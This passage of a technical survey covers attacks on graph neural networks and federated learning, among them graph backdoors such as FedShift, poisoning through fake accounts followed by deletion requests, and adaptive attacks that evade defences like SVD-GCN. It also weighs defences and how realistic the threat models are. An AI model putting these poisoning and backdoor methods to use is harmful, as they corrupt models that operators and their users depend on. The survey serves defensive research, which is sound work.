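| WikiCS | 74.6% | 35.4% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 15.8% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

A model can become robust to altered links simply by ignoring all links. The adversarially trained GPRGNN seems instead to use links when they are reliable and to lose little more than their benefit when they are not. On Cora-ML, it was about 74% accurate under attack and nine points more accurate without an attack, while later work on certificates found that a model without any links was 74% accurate. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different splits of the data.

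This outcome depended on the attack used in training. Gosch and colleagues trained a model on a small social network. When the attack had no limit for each node, the model learned to ignore the links almost completely. With the limit, the model continued to use them.

Robustness also fell when the attacker had more freedom than the defender had prepared for. On CiteSeer, the model trained against LR-BCD was 70.1% accurate under that attack but 60.9% under PR-BCD, which does not limit the changes at each node. Both attacks use gradients and change only links, so these results are little evidence of how the model would handle fake accounts or altered features.

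### Graphs with text

Most of these experiments represent each paper in the graph by a list of the words it contains. In many real networks, each node comes with full text, such as a post or a product description, which a language model can read. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents TGRB, a benchmark that compares two ways of using this text. In the first, a language model converts the text into numbers for a GNN. In the second, a language model of about seven billion parameters makes the prediction itself. The benchmark covers ten datasets from citation networks, web pages, social networks and online shops.

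Lei and colleagues attacked links and text separately, both before training and at test time. They made large changes because model rankings under weak attacks mostly reflect ordinary accuracy. They left Metattack out of their main tests, citing it as an example of attacks that were too weak or transferred poorly to other models. In 2019, by contrast, Metattack could make a GNN perform worse than a model that ignores links.

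When the attacker changed 20% of links at test time, a language model fine-tuned to read the text of each node and its neighbours did better than most GNNs built for robustness. LLaGA, another language-model method, did worse because it takes in the graph as numerical summaries, much like a GNN.

However, Lei and colleagues built the attack against a GCN that used simple word lists, then applied the altered graphs to every other model. Models that work very differently from a GCN may have withstood the attack partly because it was not built against them. Federated image models likewise looked robust until the attacker used a federated substitute model.

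The ranking reversed when the training text was corrupted. Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80% of the graph nodes in the training set. On CiteSeer, the fine-tuned language model lost 25% of its accuracy, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

The data split helps to explain the gap. Only 10% of the graph's nodes were in the training set, so although the attack altered four out of five training examples, it changed only about 8% of all the text in the graph. The language model learns mainly from the training examples, whereas a GNN also uses the text of neighbours outside the training set, nearly all of which was genuine. Few attackers could corrupt so much of a training set, so the result is better evidence about which kind of model is more sensitive than about the damage to expect in practice.

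No existing type of model withstood both altered links and altered text well. GNNGuard, an early defence that filters out links between dissimilar graph nodes, was among the best against altered links once it had a modern text encoder. It was much weaker when the attacker changed the text at test time, probably because the filter uses the text to select which links to keep. Plain GNNs did better against altered text but worse against altered links.

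Lei and colleagues' method trains a language model to check the text and links for signs of tampering before it makes a prediction. The resulting model was the most balanced of those they compared.

### Attacks through deletion requests

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. If a company has trained a model on the data, it may also have to remove the data's influence from the model. Retraining without the data would do this exactly, but it takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed faster approximate methods, known as machine unlearning.

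Zhang and colleagues turned this process into an attack. The attacker creates fake accounts, waits until the company has trained a model on them, and then asks the company to delete the accounts. The model works normally until the company deletes them.

In one simple form of unlearning, the company adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity smaller:

loss on the remaining accounts − γ × loss on the deleted accounts

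The second term increases the model's error on the deleted accounts, and γ sets the term's weight. The attacker designs the fake accounts so that this also increases the model's error on real users. The attacker trains a substitute GNN on the public graph, simulates one step of unlearning, and adjusts the fakes' features and links to increase the resulting error. This requires a copy of the training graph, but not knowledge of the company's model or its unlearning method.

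In a test on the CiteSeer graph, researchers injected fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph's nodes, then deleted them with an unlearning method called GIF. The deletion reduced accuracy from 73.8% to 20.7%, where random guessing among the six classes would give about 17%. Deleting genuine nodes instead left accuracy at about 73%, so routine deletion requests would not have revealed the problem.

The unlearning methods themselves caused part of the damage. The table shows accuracy on PubMed after the deletion for three methods. Accuracy before the deletion was between 79% and 84% in every case.

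| Accounts deleted | GIF | CEU | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing accounts, no attack | 81.8% | 79.6% | 81.6% |
| Fake accounts with random features | 77.8% | 38.5% | 70.4% |
| Fake accounts designed for the attack | 24.4% | 21.5% | 68.0% |

With CEU, deleting even random fakes halved accuracy. With gradient ascent, the designed fakes did hardly more damage than random ones. Results for the designed fakes also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points for GIF on PubMed.

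A company could limit the harm by testing the model after each batch of deletions and retraining from scratch if accuracy collapsed. Retraining would remove the fakes completely, but an attacker could make it take a lot of computing time by repeating the attack. The attack is most dangerous to operators who apply deletions automatically without checking the result.

### Federated graph learning

Federated graph learning combines distributed training with graph neural networks (GNNs). Several organisations train one GNN without sharing their graphs. Each may hold many separate graphs, such as a drug company's own set of molecules, or one part of a large network.

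Message passing then stays within each participant's own data. A fake account at one bank can't directly change what the model computes about a customer of another bank, however many links it has. It can affect that customer's result only through the parameters its own bank shares, which the server combines with those from honest participants. But the server has no access to the graphs, so it can't search them for suspicious links.

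Yang and colleagues studied backdoors in this setting in 2024 and proposed certified defences. In their attack, each malicious participant uses a generator to fit a small trigger to each of its graphs, and labels the altered graphs with the class the attacker wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Find*, reran this attack and compared it with others, including their own, FedShift.

FedShift has two stages. Before and during training, the malicious participants slightly change the features of some graph nodes, so that the altered graphs look more like the attacker's chosen class to the model. They leave the labels unchanged and keep the feature changes too small to alter the prediction, so their updates look much like those of honest participants. After training, they use the model to enlarge the changes until the model gives the wrong answer, and they combine the changes from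 several participants into one.

The table gives attack success rates when a fifth of participants were malicious (four of 20 for most datasets, two of ten for DD). The first dataset covers proteins, the next three cover molecules, and the last two cover cryptocurrency transactions and the spread of news stories. GTA is an older backdoor attack from 2021, and NI-GDBA searches for adversarial examples after training without poisoning anything.

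| Dataset | GTA | Yang and colleagues' backdoor | NI-GDBA | FedShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 6% | 3% | 59% | 88% |
| NCI109 | 98% | 84% | 66% | 98% |
| Mutagenicity | 99% | 56% | 12% | 99% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 99% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Gossipcop | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |

At this share of attackers, GTA worked about as well as FedShift on five of the six datasets. FedShift's advantage appeared when Liu and colleagues added honest participants until only 5% were malicious. The older methods' success rates then dropped by 26% to 53% on average, because honest updates diluted the backdoor, while FedShift's dropped by less than 5%. But FedShift's success is less consistent than these results suggest. In a separate test with the same limits on poisoning, it succeeded only 67% of the time on Mutagenicity and 69% on NCI109.

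The results for NI-GDBA are in some ways more worrying, because on three datasets, participants who followed every rule during training could still fool the finished model every time. Kim and colleagues found the same for image models.

Some of these models may have been easy to fool because they were poor to begin with. Each dataset has only two classes, and the model attacked by FedShift classified just 61% of unaltered graphs correctly on FRANKENSTEIN and 62% on DD.

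Liu and colleagues also tested Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold, a defence that looks for participants with suspiciously similar updates. They report a score that combines the attack's success rate with the model's ordinary accuracy:

score = success rate × accuracy^(success rate)

FedShift had the highest score or shared it in every test, but it is hard to tell from the score what the defences achieved. With Krum on Gossipcop, for instance, NI-GDBA scored 0.50. This could mean that Krum left the model no better than guessing and stopped none of the attacks, or that it stopped 45% of them and the model was 84% accurate.

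### A defence that reads the links

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for participants who each hold part of one large graph. The software on each device first scores every link with simple rules, such as whether the two nodes share neighbours. It then describes the most suspicious links in words and has a small language model rate how normal they look. The GNN gives less weight to links with bad ratings but does not delete them. On the server, a larger language model rates the participants' behaviour in a similar way, and the server gives less weight to updates from participants with bad ratings.

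Zhou and colleagues simulated 20 participants and attacked 60% of them, using three backdoors that other researchers had designed for ordinary GNNs. The table shows attack success rates without a defence and with FedLSG. Flickr is a network of photographs.

| Dataset | DPGBA | DPGBA with FedLSG | UGBA | UGBA with FedLSG | SBA | SBA with FedLSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 92.4% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 2.8% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
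| PubMed | 93.5% | 7.6% | 94.2% | 32.3% | 51.0% | 0.1% |
| Flickr | 87.2% | 4.5% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| arXiv | 95.4% | 30.2% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FedLSG reduced ordinary accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and often raised it slightly. SBA failed on the two largest graphs even without a defence. Zhou and colleagues attribute this failure to SBA's simple triggers, whose effect weakens as the model combines information from a large graph.

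Other defences worked much better on some datasets than on others. One that adjusts how the server applies the participants' updates cut UGBA's success rate from 99.5% to 1.8% on arXiv, but only from 99.7% to 97.6% on CiteSeer.

FedLSG can work when 60% of participants are malicious because it also examines the links on each device, whereas the limit of one half applies to servers that only compare updates. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of compromised participants from 10 to all 50, and the attack's success rate stayed low. When all 50 were compromised, there were no honest participants to compare against, so the defence must have worked mainly by weakening the triggers inside each participant's graph.

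FedLSG therefore depends on software that runs on the attacker's own device. Zhou and colleagues assume that attackers can change their data but not the training process. An attacker who controlled the device could turn off the filter and send any update, leaving only the server's ratings as protection.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole defence and designed their triggers to evade it. They report only a slight increase in attack success, which is stronger evidence than most graph defences have. However, those attackers still ran the defence honestly.

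### Whether the combination is worse

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained a model centrally on the same poisoned graphs, so their experiments do not show whether federated graph learning is more vulnerable than centralized graph learning. They also did not compare graphs with other kinds of data under the same attack. The high success rates could come from the graphs, the federated training or the large share of attackers.

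Distributed training could make a GNN either more or less vulnerable to attack. Honest participants dilute a backdoor, as the falling success of the older attacks shows, and splitting up the graph stops a malicious link from directly affecting other participants' data. But every participant receives a copy of the model to test attacks on, and nobody can filter the combined graph. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same GNN centrally and across devices with the same number of poisoned graphs, then repeat both runs on data without links.

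## Experiments repeated under more realistic conditions

Many of the attacks described so far succeeded in simulations that favoured the attacker. Several groups have since repeated these attacks under conditions closer to those of a working system.

### The cost of controlling many phones

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach the 25% share of devices that earlier studies assumed. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

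At an estimated $25 each, the phones needed for the attack would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into each phone's software, avoid detection, and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone who managed all this could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore set much lower limits. They assume that an attacker can send malicious updates from at most 0.01% of devices, because this requires breaking into each one, and can poison the data on at most 0.1%. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks. On a network of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices. At $25 each, they would cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford.

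The limits also assume that the operator can keep out fake devices. An attacker who could register software that imitates a phone would not need to buy real ones.

### Accuracy with very few malicious devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 34,000 devices. The largest used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and the server picked 50 devices in each round. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of customers' shopping records.

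| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of devices poison their data | 0.01% send malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of ten percentage points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase does not fit their conclusion that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a deployed service, because a competitor could benefit from it.

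The size of the loss is also uncertain. The table uses figures from the paper's introduction, but the detailed results for FEMNIST show a loss of about two points from malicious updates and five from poisoned data.

The recorded accuracy is the highest that the model reached in any round, so it leaves out any damage after that point. This makes plain averaging look safer than it is. On FEMNIST, an attacker with 0.01% of the devices controls about three. The server has a 0.44% chance of picking at least one of them in a given round, and an 89% chance of doing so at some point in 500 rounds. Under plain averaging, one such pick is enough to ruin the model, so the recorded accuracy depends heavily on how far training had got before the server first picked one of the attacker's devices. An operator could save and test earlier versions of the model and go back to the best one, but this would be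 an additional defence.

A large service would also pick malicious devices more often. Some systems use up to 5,000 devices per round. At that size, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all devices would be present in about 39% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that malicious updates do more damage under plain averaging when the server picks more devices.

Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point even when 1% of devices were malicious. The attackers adapted their updates to each rule, so the small losses are not obviously due to weak attacks. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices malicious, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% with norm clipping.

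Norm clipping takes about as much computation as plain averaging, while the computation for Multi-Krum grows with the square of the number of devices in a round. The more complicated rules did not always protect better. When 10% of devices were malicious, attacks on FEMNIST did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm clipping.

Limiting how much data each device can contribute also helped against data poisoning. In the main tests, each malicious device could hold tens of thousands of poisoned examples, while an honest one held 20 to 50 on average. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the damage was negligible when 1% of devices were malicious and each held 1,000 times as much data as the average honest device.

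Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered networks of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Data poisoning had almost no effect there, even with plain averaging. They did not test malicious updates in this setting because they think an attacker is unlikely to take over a professionally run system for long, and a member is unlikely to risk breaking its contract.

All these attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who only changes labels can plant a backdoor despite some of the best defences.

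### Backdoors from randomly chosen devices

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They object to several common assumptions about attackers:

- Many experiments guarantee that malicious devices take part in every round, although real servers pick devices at random.
- Some attackers can see the honest devices' updates before sending their own. A real attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest device and might miss the deadline.
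- Some attackers greatly enlarge their updates, which can reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and so reveal the attack.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 devices, one to ten of them malicious. In each round, the server picked ten devices at random and used plain averaging, the usual choice on real platforms, with no defence. In the practical condition, the devices held different data, worked at different speeds and sometimes lost their connection. In the ideal condition, they had similar equipment, reliable connections and similar data, except that the FEMNIST dataset kept its original division by writer.

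Shejwalkar and colleagues consider even one malicious device in 100 too large a share to be realistic for phones. In a network of a billion phones, that would be ten million devices. The set-up is more plausible for a small network, where an attacker might need only a few machines.

Chen and colleagues also averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and reported how much it varied. Researchers often report the rate in the last round, which can be misleading if the rate fluctuates. For example, if it is 95%, 20%, 90%, 15% and 95% in the last five rounds, the final figure is 95% but the average is 63%. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, because an operator would probably notice a large drop.

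Under ideal conditions, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, the EdgeCase attack from *Attack of the Tails* remained consistently effective. Three other attacks had much lower success rates, however many devices were malicious.
- On Purchase100, also based on shopping records, an attack that splits the trigger among several devices had a high success rate at one share of attackers. Ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so the attack would have been easy to notice.
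- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates. The stronger attacks on the two text datasets also did little harm to ordinary accuracy.

Adding malicious devices did not always make an attack more successful, and success rates often varied widely between rounds on the image and tabular datasets. Model replacement did badly on both tabular datasets, perhaps partly because it relies on enlarged updates, which the practical setting rules out.

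Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to random selection, small numbers of attackers and differences between devices. But the settings they list for the two conditions differ only in the devices' data, speed and connections, so the comparison does not show how much random selection matters. They left out the results for attacks that lower accuracy because those results were incomplete.

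### How often an attacker gets picked

Chen and colleagues argue that attacks lasting several rounds are unrealistic because, if the server picks 10% of devices at random each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But this is the chance that the server picks one particular device five times in a row. An attacker with several devices needs only one of them to be picked each round, which is more likely.

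With ten malicious devices among 100, the most that Chen and colleagues tested, the chance that all ten picks are honest is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

At least one malicious device takes part in about 67% of rounds. The chance of this in five rounds in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13%, which is more than 13,000 times their figure. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 2,000 rounds, so such an attacker would almost certainly get many runs of five.

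The original figure is correct for an attacker with only one device. Getting many malicious devices into the same round is also much harder. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 devices to be 99% sure that at least four of the ten picked are malicious. Random selection is therefore a serious obstacle to attacks that need a large share of each round, but much less of one when an attack only needs a malicious device to be picked regularly.

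### One changed link per target

Tests of attacks on graphs also differ in their conditions, so their results are hard to compare. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated tests of seven attacks and eight defences on six graphs under common conditions. More than three quarters of the 453,461 training runs were used to find good settings for the models. Earlier studies had often attacked models with fixed settings, whereas someone deploying a model would normally tune it first.

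The attacker knew the training data and labels but not the model, so it used a substitute model to plan attacks. One of the seven attacks, a deliberately naive baseline that Ngo and colleagues devised, used neither a substitute model nor optimisation. It chose which links to change based on the nodes' features and numbers of links.

The table shows how often Nettack and the baseline caused an error when they could make one change per target after training. The targets were graph nodes the model had originally classified correctly. GNNGuard is the defence that filters out links between dissimilar nodes.

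| Dataset | Standard GNN, baseline | Standard GNN, Nettack | GNNGuard, baseline | GNNGuard, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2% | 29.6% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| CiteSeer | 15.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| PubMed | 10.9% | 33.7% | 6.5% | 2.9% |

A single link misled the standard GNN on more than a quarter of the targets, so the vulnerability remains under realistic conditions. On Cora, however, a baseline attack with no optimisation achieved nearly half of Nettack's success rate. Against models defended by GNNGuard, Nettack had almost no advantage over the baseline on Cora or CiteSeer and did worse on PubMed. Across the defended models on these three graphs, the baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 comparisons of attacks made after training. The optimised attacks may do worse because they choose links that harm an undefended substitute model, and a defence can filter out those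 links.

GNNGuard's average error rate on these graphs rose from about 5% when the attacker made one change to 18% when the attacker made five.

GNNGuard also had an error rate of zero on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. It achieved this only by deleting every link in the graph, so the attacks could have no effect.

Tuning the models had mixed effects on their robustness. On Cora and CiteSeer, tuned models were generally more vulnerable than those with fixed settings, while on PubMed some were more robust. On the large arXiv citation graph, only three attacks finished within 120 hours, but the most successful misled a standard GNN on 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five.

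### How the choice of targets affects the result

Many studies copied their choice of targets from the original Nettack experiments, which used the ten nodes that the model classified most confidently, ten that it only just classified correctly, and 20 chosen at random. An attack can easily change the model's prediction for the borderline nodes, which made up a quarter of the targets. Most nodes in these graphs have few links, so the random choices rarely included a well-connected one.

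Ngo and colleagues found that even undefended models had error rates of only 5% to 28% on well-connected graph nodes, where one false link has less effect. If an attack succeeded on 50% of poorly connected targets and 10% of well-connected ones, its measured success rate would be 50% in a test using only poorly connected targets but 30% in a test using equal numbers of both, even though the model and attack were the same.

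Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per run. They kept ten confident and ten borderline cases, reduced the random choices to ten, and added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. This sample gives a better picture of which nodes are vulnerable, but it is not representative either. The ten best-connected of Cora's 2,708 papers make up a fifth of the targets. The 29.6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all papers that one false link could move to the wrong class.

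The relevant targets depend on the application. Discrediting a popular account requires attacking a well-connected node, whereas a new account opened to commit fraud starts with hardly any links. For a fraud detector, the high error rates on poorly connected nodes may therefore matter more.

### When a change alters the right answer

As the tests of PR-BCD suggested, an attack can change a node's links so much that a different prediction may be correct. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with artificial graphs generated from known probabilities, which let them calculate the most likely class of every node before and after an attack. They count an attack as adversarial only if the model's prediction changes while the most likely class stays the same. They also define the opposite error, over-robustness, in which the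 most likely class changes but the model keeps its old prediction.

In their graphs, two nodes of the same class had a 0.63% chance of being linked, and two of different classes had a 0.15% chance. They chose these values to match the average numbers of links in Cora. Suppose the two classes are biology and physics papers. Each link to a biology paper then multiplies the odds that a paper is about biology by about 4.2. If a paper has links to three biology papers and one physics paper, and its features give no information, the odds are about 4.2², or 18 to 1, in favour of biology. If an attacker adds three links to physics papers, the odds become about 4.2 to 1 in favour of physics.

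The table shows how often the most likely class changed when an attacker linked graph nodes to others of the opposite class. Each row describes graphs with more informative features than the row above. The accuracy figures are for the best possible classifier.

| Accuracy from features alone | Accuracy from features and links | Class changed, one added link | Class changed, three added links | Class changed, two more added links than the node had |
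|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

When links carry much of the information, even a limit that sounds strict can let an attacker change the right answer for many graph nodes. Some of the large accuracy losses in earlier experiments therefore probably include predictions that changed because the right answer did. This objection applies less to the single-link attacks of Ngo and colleagues. In artificial graphs where features alone gave 76.5% accuracy, one added link changed the most likely class of only 6.8% of graph nodes. This is well below Nettack's 29.6% on Cora, although the two experiments chose their targets differently.

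Every GNN that Gosch and colleagues tested was over-robust, meaning that it kept the same prediction in some cases where the prediction should have changed. In one setting, these cases made up 30.3% of a standard GNN's measured robustness. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, they made up 11.4%. Combining the GNN's predictions with the known labels of nearby nodes reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

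A model can make both kinds of error, so over-robustness does not mean that GNNs are safe. Gosch and colleagues also found that correcting for changed answers barely affected the ranking of models under strong attacks, but could change it considerably under weak ones. They proved that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when a model classifies a newly added graph node, because the best possible classifier achieves both. The proof does not show that a GNN can learn that classifier.

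The evidence from real graphs is indirect, because nobody knows the probabilities that produced them. On Cora-ML, at least half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted class after gaining more than ten links to papers of another class. This looks like over-robustness, but Gosch and colleagues could not check it against a known right answer.

Their definition also suits some applications better than others, because it treats the right answer as the one that best fits the visible graph. If a fraudster acquires links to honest customers and the model then classifies the account as honest, the attack has worked, even if that was the best possible guess from the altered data.

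### Attackers who study the defence

The main objection to these more reassuring results is that an average over a fixed set of attacks does not show the most a determined attacker could do. Ngo and colleagues say their benchmark did not cover attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They did include a version of PR-BCD aimed directly at the defended models, and it did little better than the ordinary version. But PR-BCD is a general method, so this result does not show how well the defences would withstand attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

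In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences, chose seven popular ones of different kinds before running any experiments, and designed an attack for each. Against these attacks, most of the seven were no more robust than an undefended GNN, or only slightly more, and some were less robust. The seven included GNNGuard, the most effective defence against the standard attacks in the benchmark on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

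One defence, SVD-GCN, simplifies the graph by keeping only its broadest patterns of links. This removes most of the links that Nettack adds, because they do not fit those patterns. It also makes the model's gradient unstable, so harmful links are hard to find with ordinary gradient attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the simplification step with an approximation that weights each possible new link by how well it fits the broad patterns. They used this version to search for links that would survive the simplification and cause errors, then tested those links on the unmodified defence. Accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

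The same approach works against other filters. If a defence deletes links between papers with too few words in common, the attacker can add links only between papers that share enough. Many defences had relied on a difference between normal links and those that one particular attack happened to add.

Testing a model against an attack gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack may exist, while a certificate gives a lower limit. If an attack leaves 70% of predictions correct and certificates guarantee 50% against the same number of changes, accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 50% and 70%. Ngo and colleagues did not test certificates, so their low error rates do not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

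Even with a low average error rate, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. Nettack misled GNNGuard on 6.8% of targets on Cora. If each of 50 fraudulent accounts independently had a 6.8% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.932⁵⁰, or about 97%.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that simpler tests are still useful, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. A test with standard attacks can indicate how well a defence would work against someone who copies published methods, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who has studied the defence.

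In federated learning, an attacker can choose the method that suits the data. Most of the backdoors Chen and colleagues tried on the hospital records did poorly, but one worked, and an attacker needs only one. A malicious participant could test several attacks on its own copy of the shared model before choosing which to use.

Better-designed attacks help less when the attacker controls few devices. The server will rarely pick an attacker's three phones out of 34,000 for a training round, however well designed their malicious updates are, and norm clipping limits the effect of each update. Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that simple defences keep accuracy losses low is therefore more likely to hold against new attacks on accuracy than results that depend on a filter recognising malicious updates. The finding would no longer apply if the attacker could cheaply register thousands of fake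 phones.

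## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioners

Google and Apple train models with their customers' phones, and several projects have trained language models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. Engineers have published detailed accounts of how these systems work, but very little about attacks on them. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do than of how often people have attempted attacks.

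### What federated learning platforms offer

Chen and colleagues, who retested backdoors under practical conditions, also compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from academia. Only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list a robust aggregation rule. All three offer Krum, and FedScope and Flower also offer Bulyan. The other 11 list no protection against malicious updates, although all 14 list at least one technique for protecting privacy.

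Six of the platforms only simulate federated learning. Of the eight that support real deployments, two list a robust rule. The comparison doesn't show how many users turn these rules on, and it leaves out private systems such as the one that trains Google's keyboard.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers avoid the published defences because they are complicated or need a lot of computation or extra infrastructure. Heavy computation is a good reason to avoid a slow rule like DnC, but norm clipping needs only about as much computation as plain averaging.

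Many operators may already use clipping as part of differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. The noise can only hide contributions of a limited size, so the system first clips each device's update. Twelve of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had used it to train more than 30 language models for Gboard. An operator who adopts differential privacy also gets some protection against attacks on accuracy, though clipping barely reduced the success of backdoors in the FLPoison benchmark.

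Developers may also think the threat is too small to justify anything more, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued for large networks of phones, or they may have neglected it. The main challenges that Daly and colleagues list are training very large models, proving to outsiders that the server protects privacy, and coordinating millions of unreliable devices. They discuss Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, but only as a way for a dishonest service provider to extract someone's private information. The list is consistent with engineers having studied poisoning and dismissed it, or never having looked into it.

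### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. Google developed it because an update can reveal private details of the data used to compute it. Suppose three phones hold the values 2, 3 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 50, 20 and 70, the phones might send 72, 23 and −86. The server can't work out the original values, but the secrets cancel in the total, which is 9.

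*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's system totaled masked updates from phones in four steps. The phones set up their secrets in the first two steps and upload their masked updates in the third. In the fourth, they reveal just enough information for the server to unmask the total, even if some phones have dropped out.

Masking also hides malicious updates. If the third phone sends −100 instead of 4, the server receives −190 from it and gets a total of −95. The total is clearly wrong, but the server can't tell which phone is responsible, because a masked number could stand for any update. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all require individual updates, so the server can't use them in their standard forms. It can't clip the updates either, so each phone has to clip its own, and a phone with altered software could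 skip this step.

Half of the 14 platforms, including IBM FL and Flower, list secure aggregation. Their users can choose a robust aggregation rule or secure aggregation, but can't easily combine the two.

Google's 2019 system applied secure aggregation to separate groups of devices because the computation required grew with the square of the number of devices. The system then added up the group totals without masking them, so a server could apply a robust rule to these totals, much as bucketing does. A later version of secure aggregation handled thousands of devices at once, which leaves fewer group totals to compare.

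### Which phones take part

With individual updates hidden, Google relied partly on controlling which devices could join. Android can attest that a phone and its software are genuine, which makes it harder to register thousands of fake phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' low estimates of the threat depend on this kind of control. Bonawitz and colleagues say attestation gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices. They leave open the problem of content farms, where people use genuine, unaltered phones to feed text of their choosing to a model.

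Google's server kept information about a training round in memory only until it had combined all the updates, and stored no record of individual ones. This prevented anyone who broke into the data centre from stealing old updates, but it also meant that engineers who discovered a backdoor months later could not trace it to the update that introduced it.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, which also admitted only genuine devices. Each phone added noise to its update and encrypted it. A server program decrypted the updates in memory and averaged them, without secure aggregation. The program could in principle have compared individual updates, although the noise would have made a malicious one harder to recognise. Apple also removed information that could identify a device, which would have made it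 hard to spot a phone that repeatedly sent bad updates.

Google's server chose participants from the phones that had checked in, while each Apple phone decided whether to take part by a random draw, using a probability set by the server. An Apple phone with altered software could have skipped the draw and taken part every time, if it still passed the check that it was genuine.

Google's selection was not perfectly random either. It favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). When Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point but only 8.5 million contributed. An attacker could have improved their phones' odds of being selected by leaving them plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi all day. Google limited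 how often a phone could contribute, for example to once every six days, which would have reduced this advantage. The experiments that assume purely random selection may still underestimate how often a determined attacker would be picked.

### Gboard's move to protected servers

Phones no longer do the training in Google's newest system. Daly and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. The phone checks a public log that lists which programs may process its data.
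2. It encrypts its training data and uploads them.
3. A key service releases the decryption keys only to the listed programs. These run in trusted execution environments, which are parts of a server's hardware that keep data hidden even from the company operating the server.
4. The program trains the model inside this hardware and releases only results that include enough noise to protect privacy.

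Daly and colleagues present calculating every update on the server as an improvement in privacy and speed, but it also limits attackers. A phone with altered software can no longer send arbitrary numbers as its update and can only upload false data. Boudou and colleagues had proposed cryptographic proofs to impose the same restriction.

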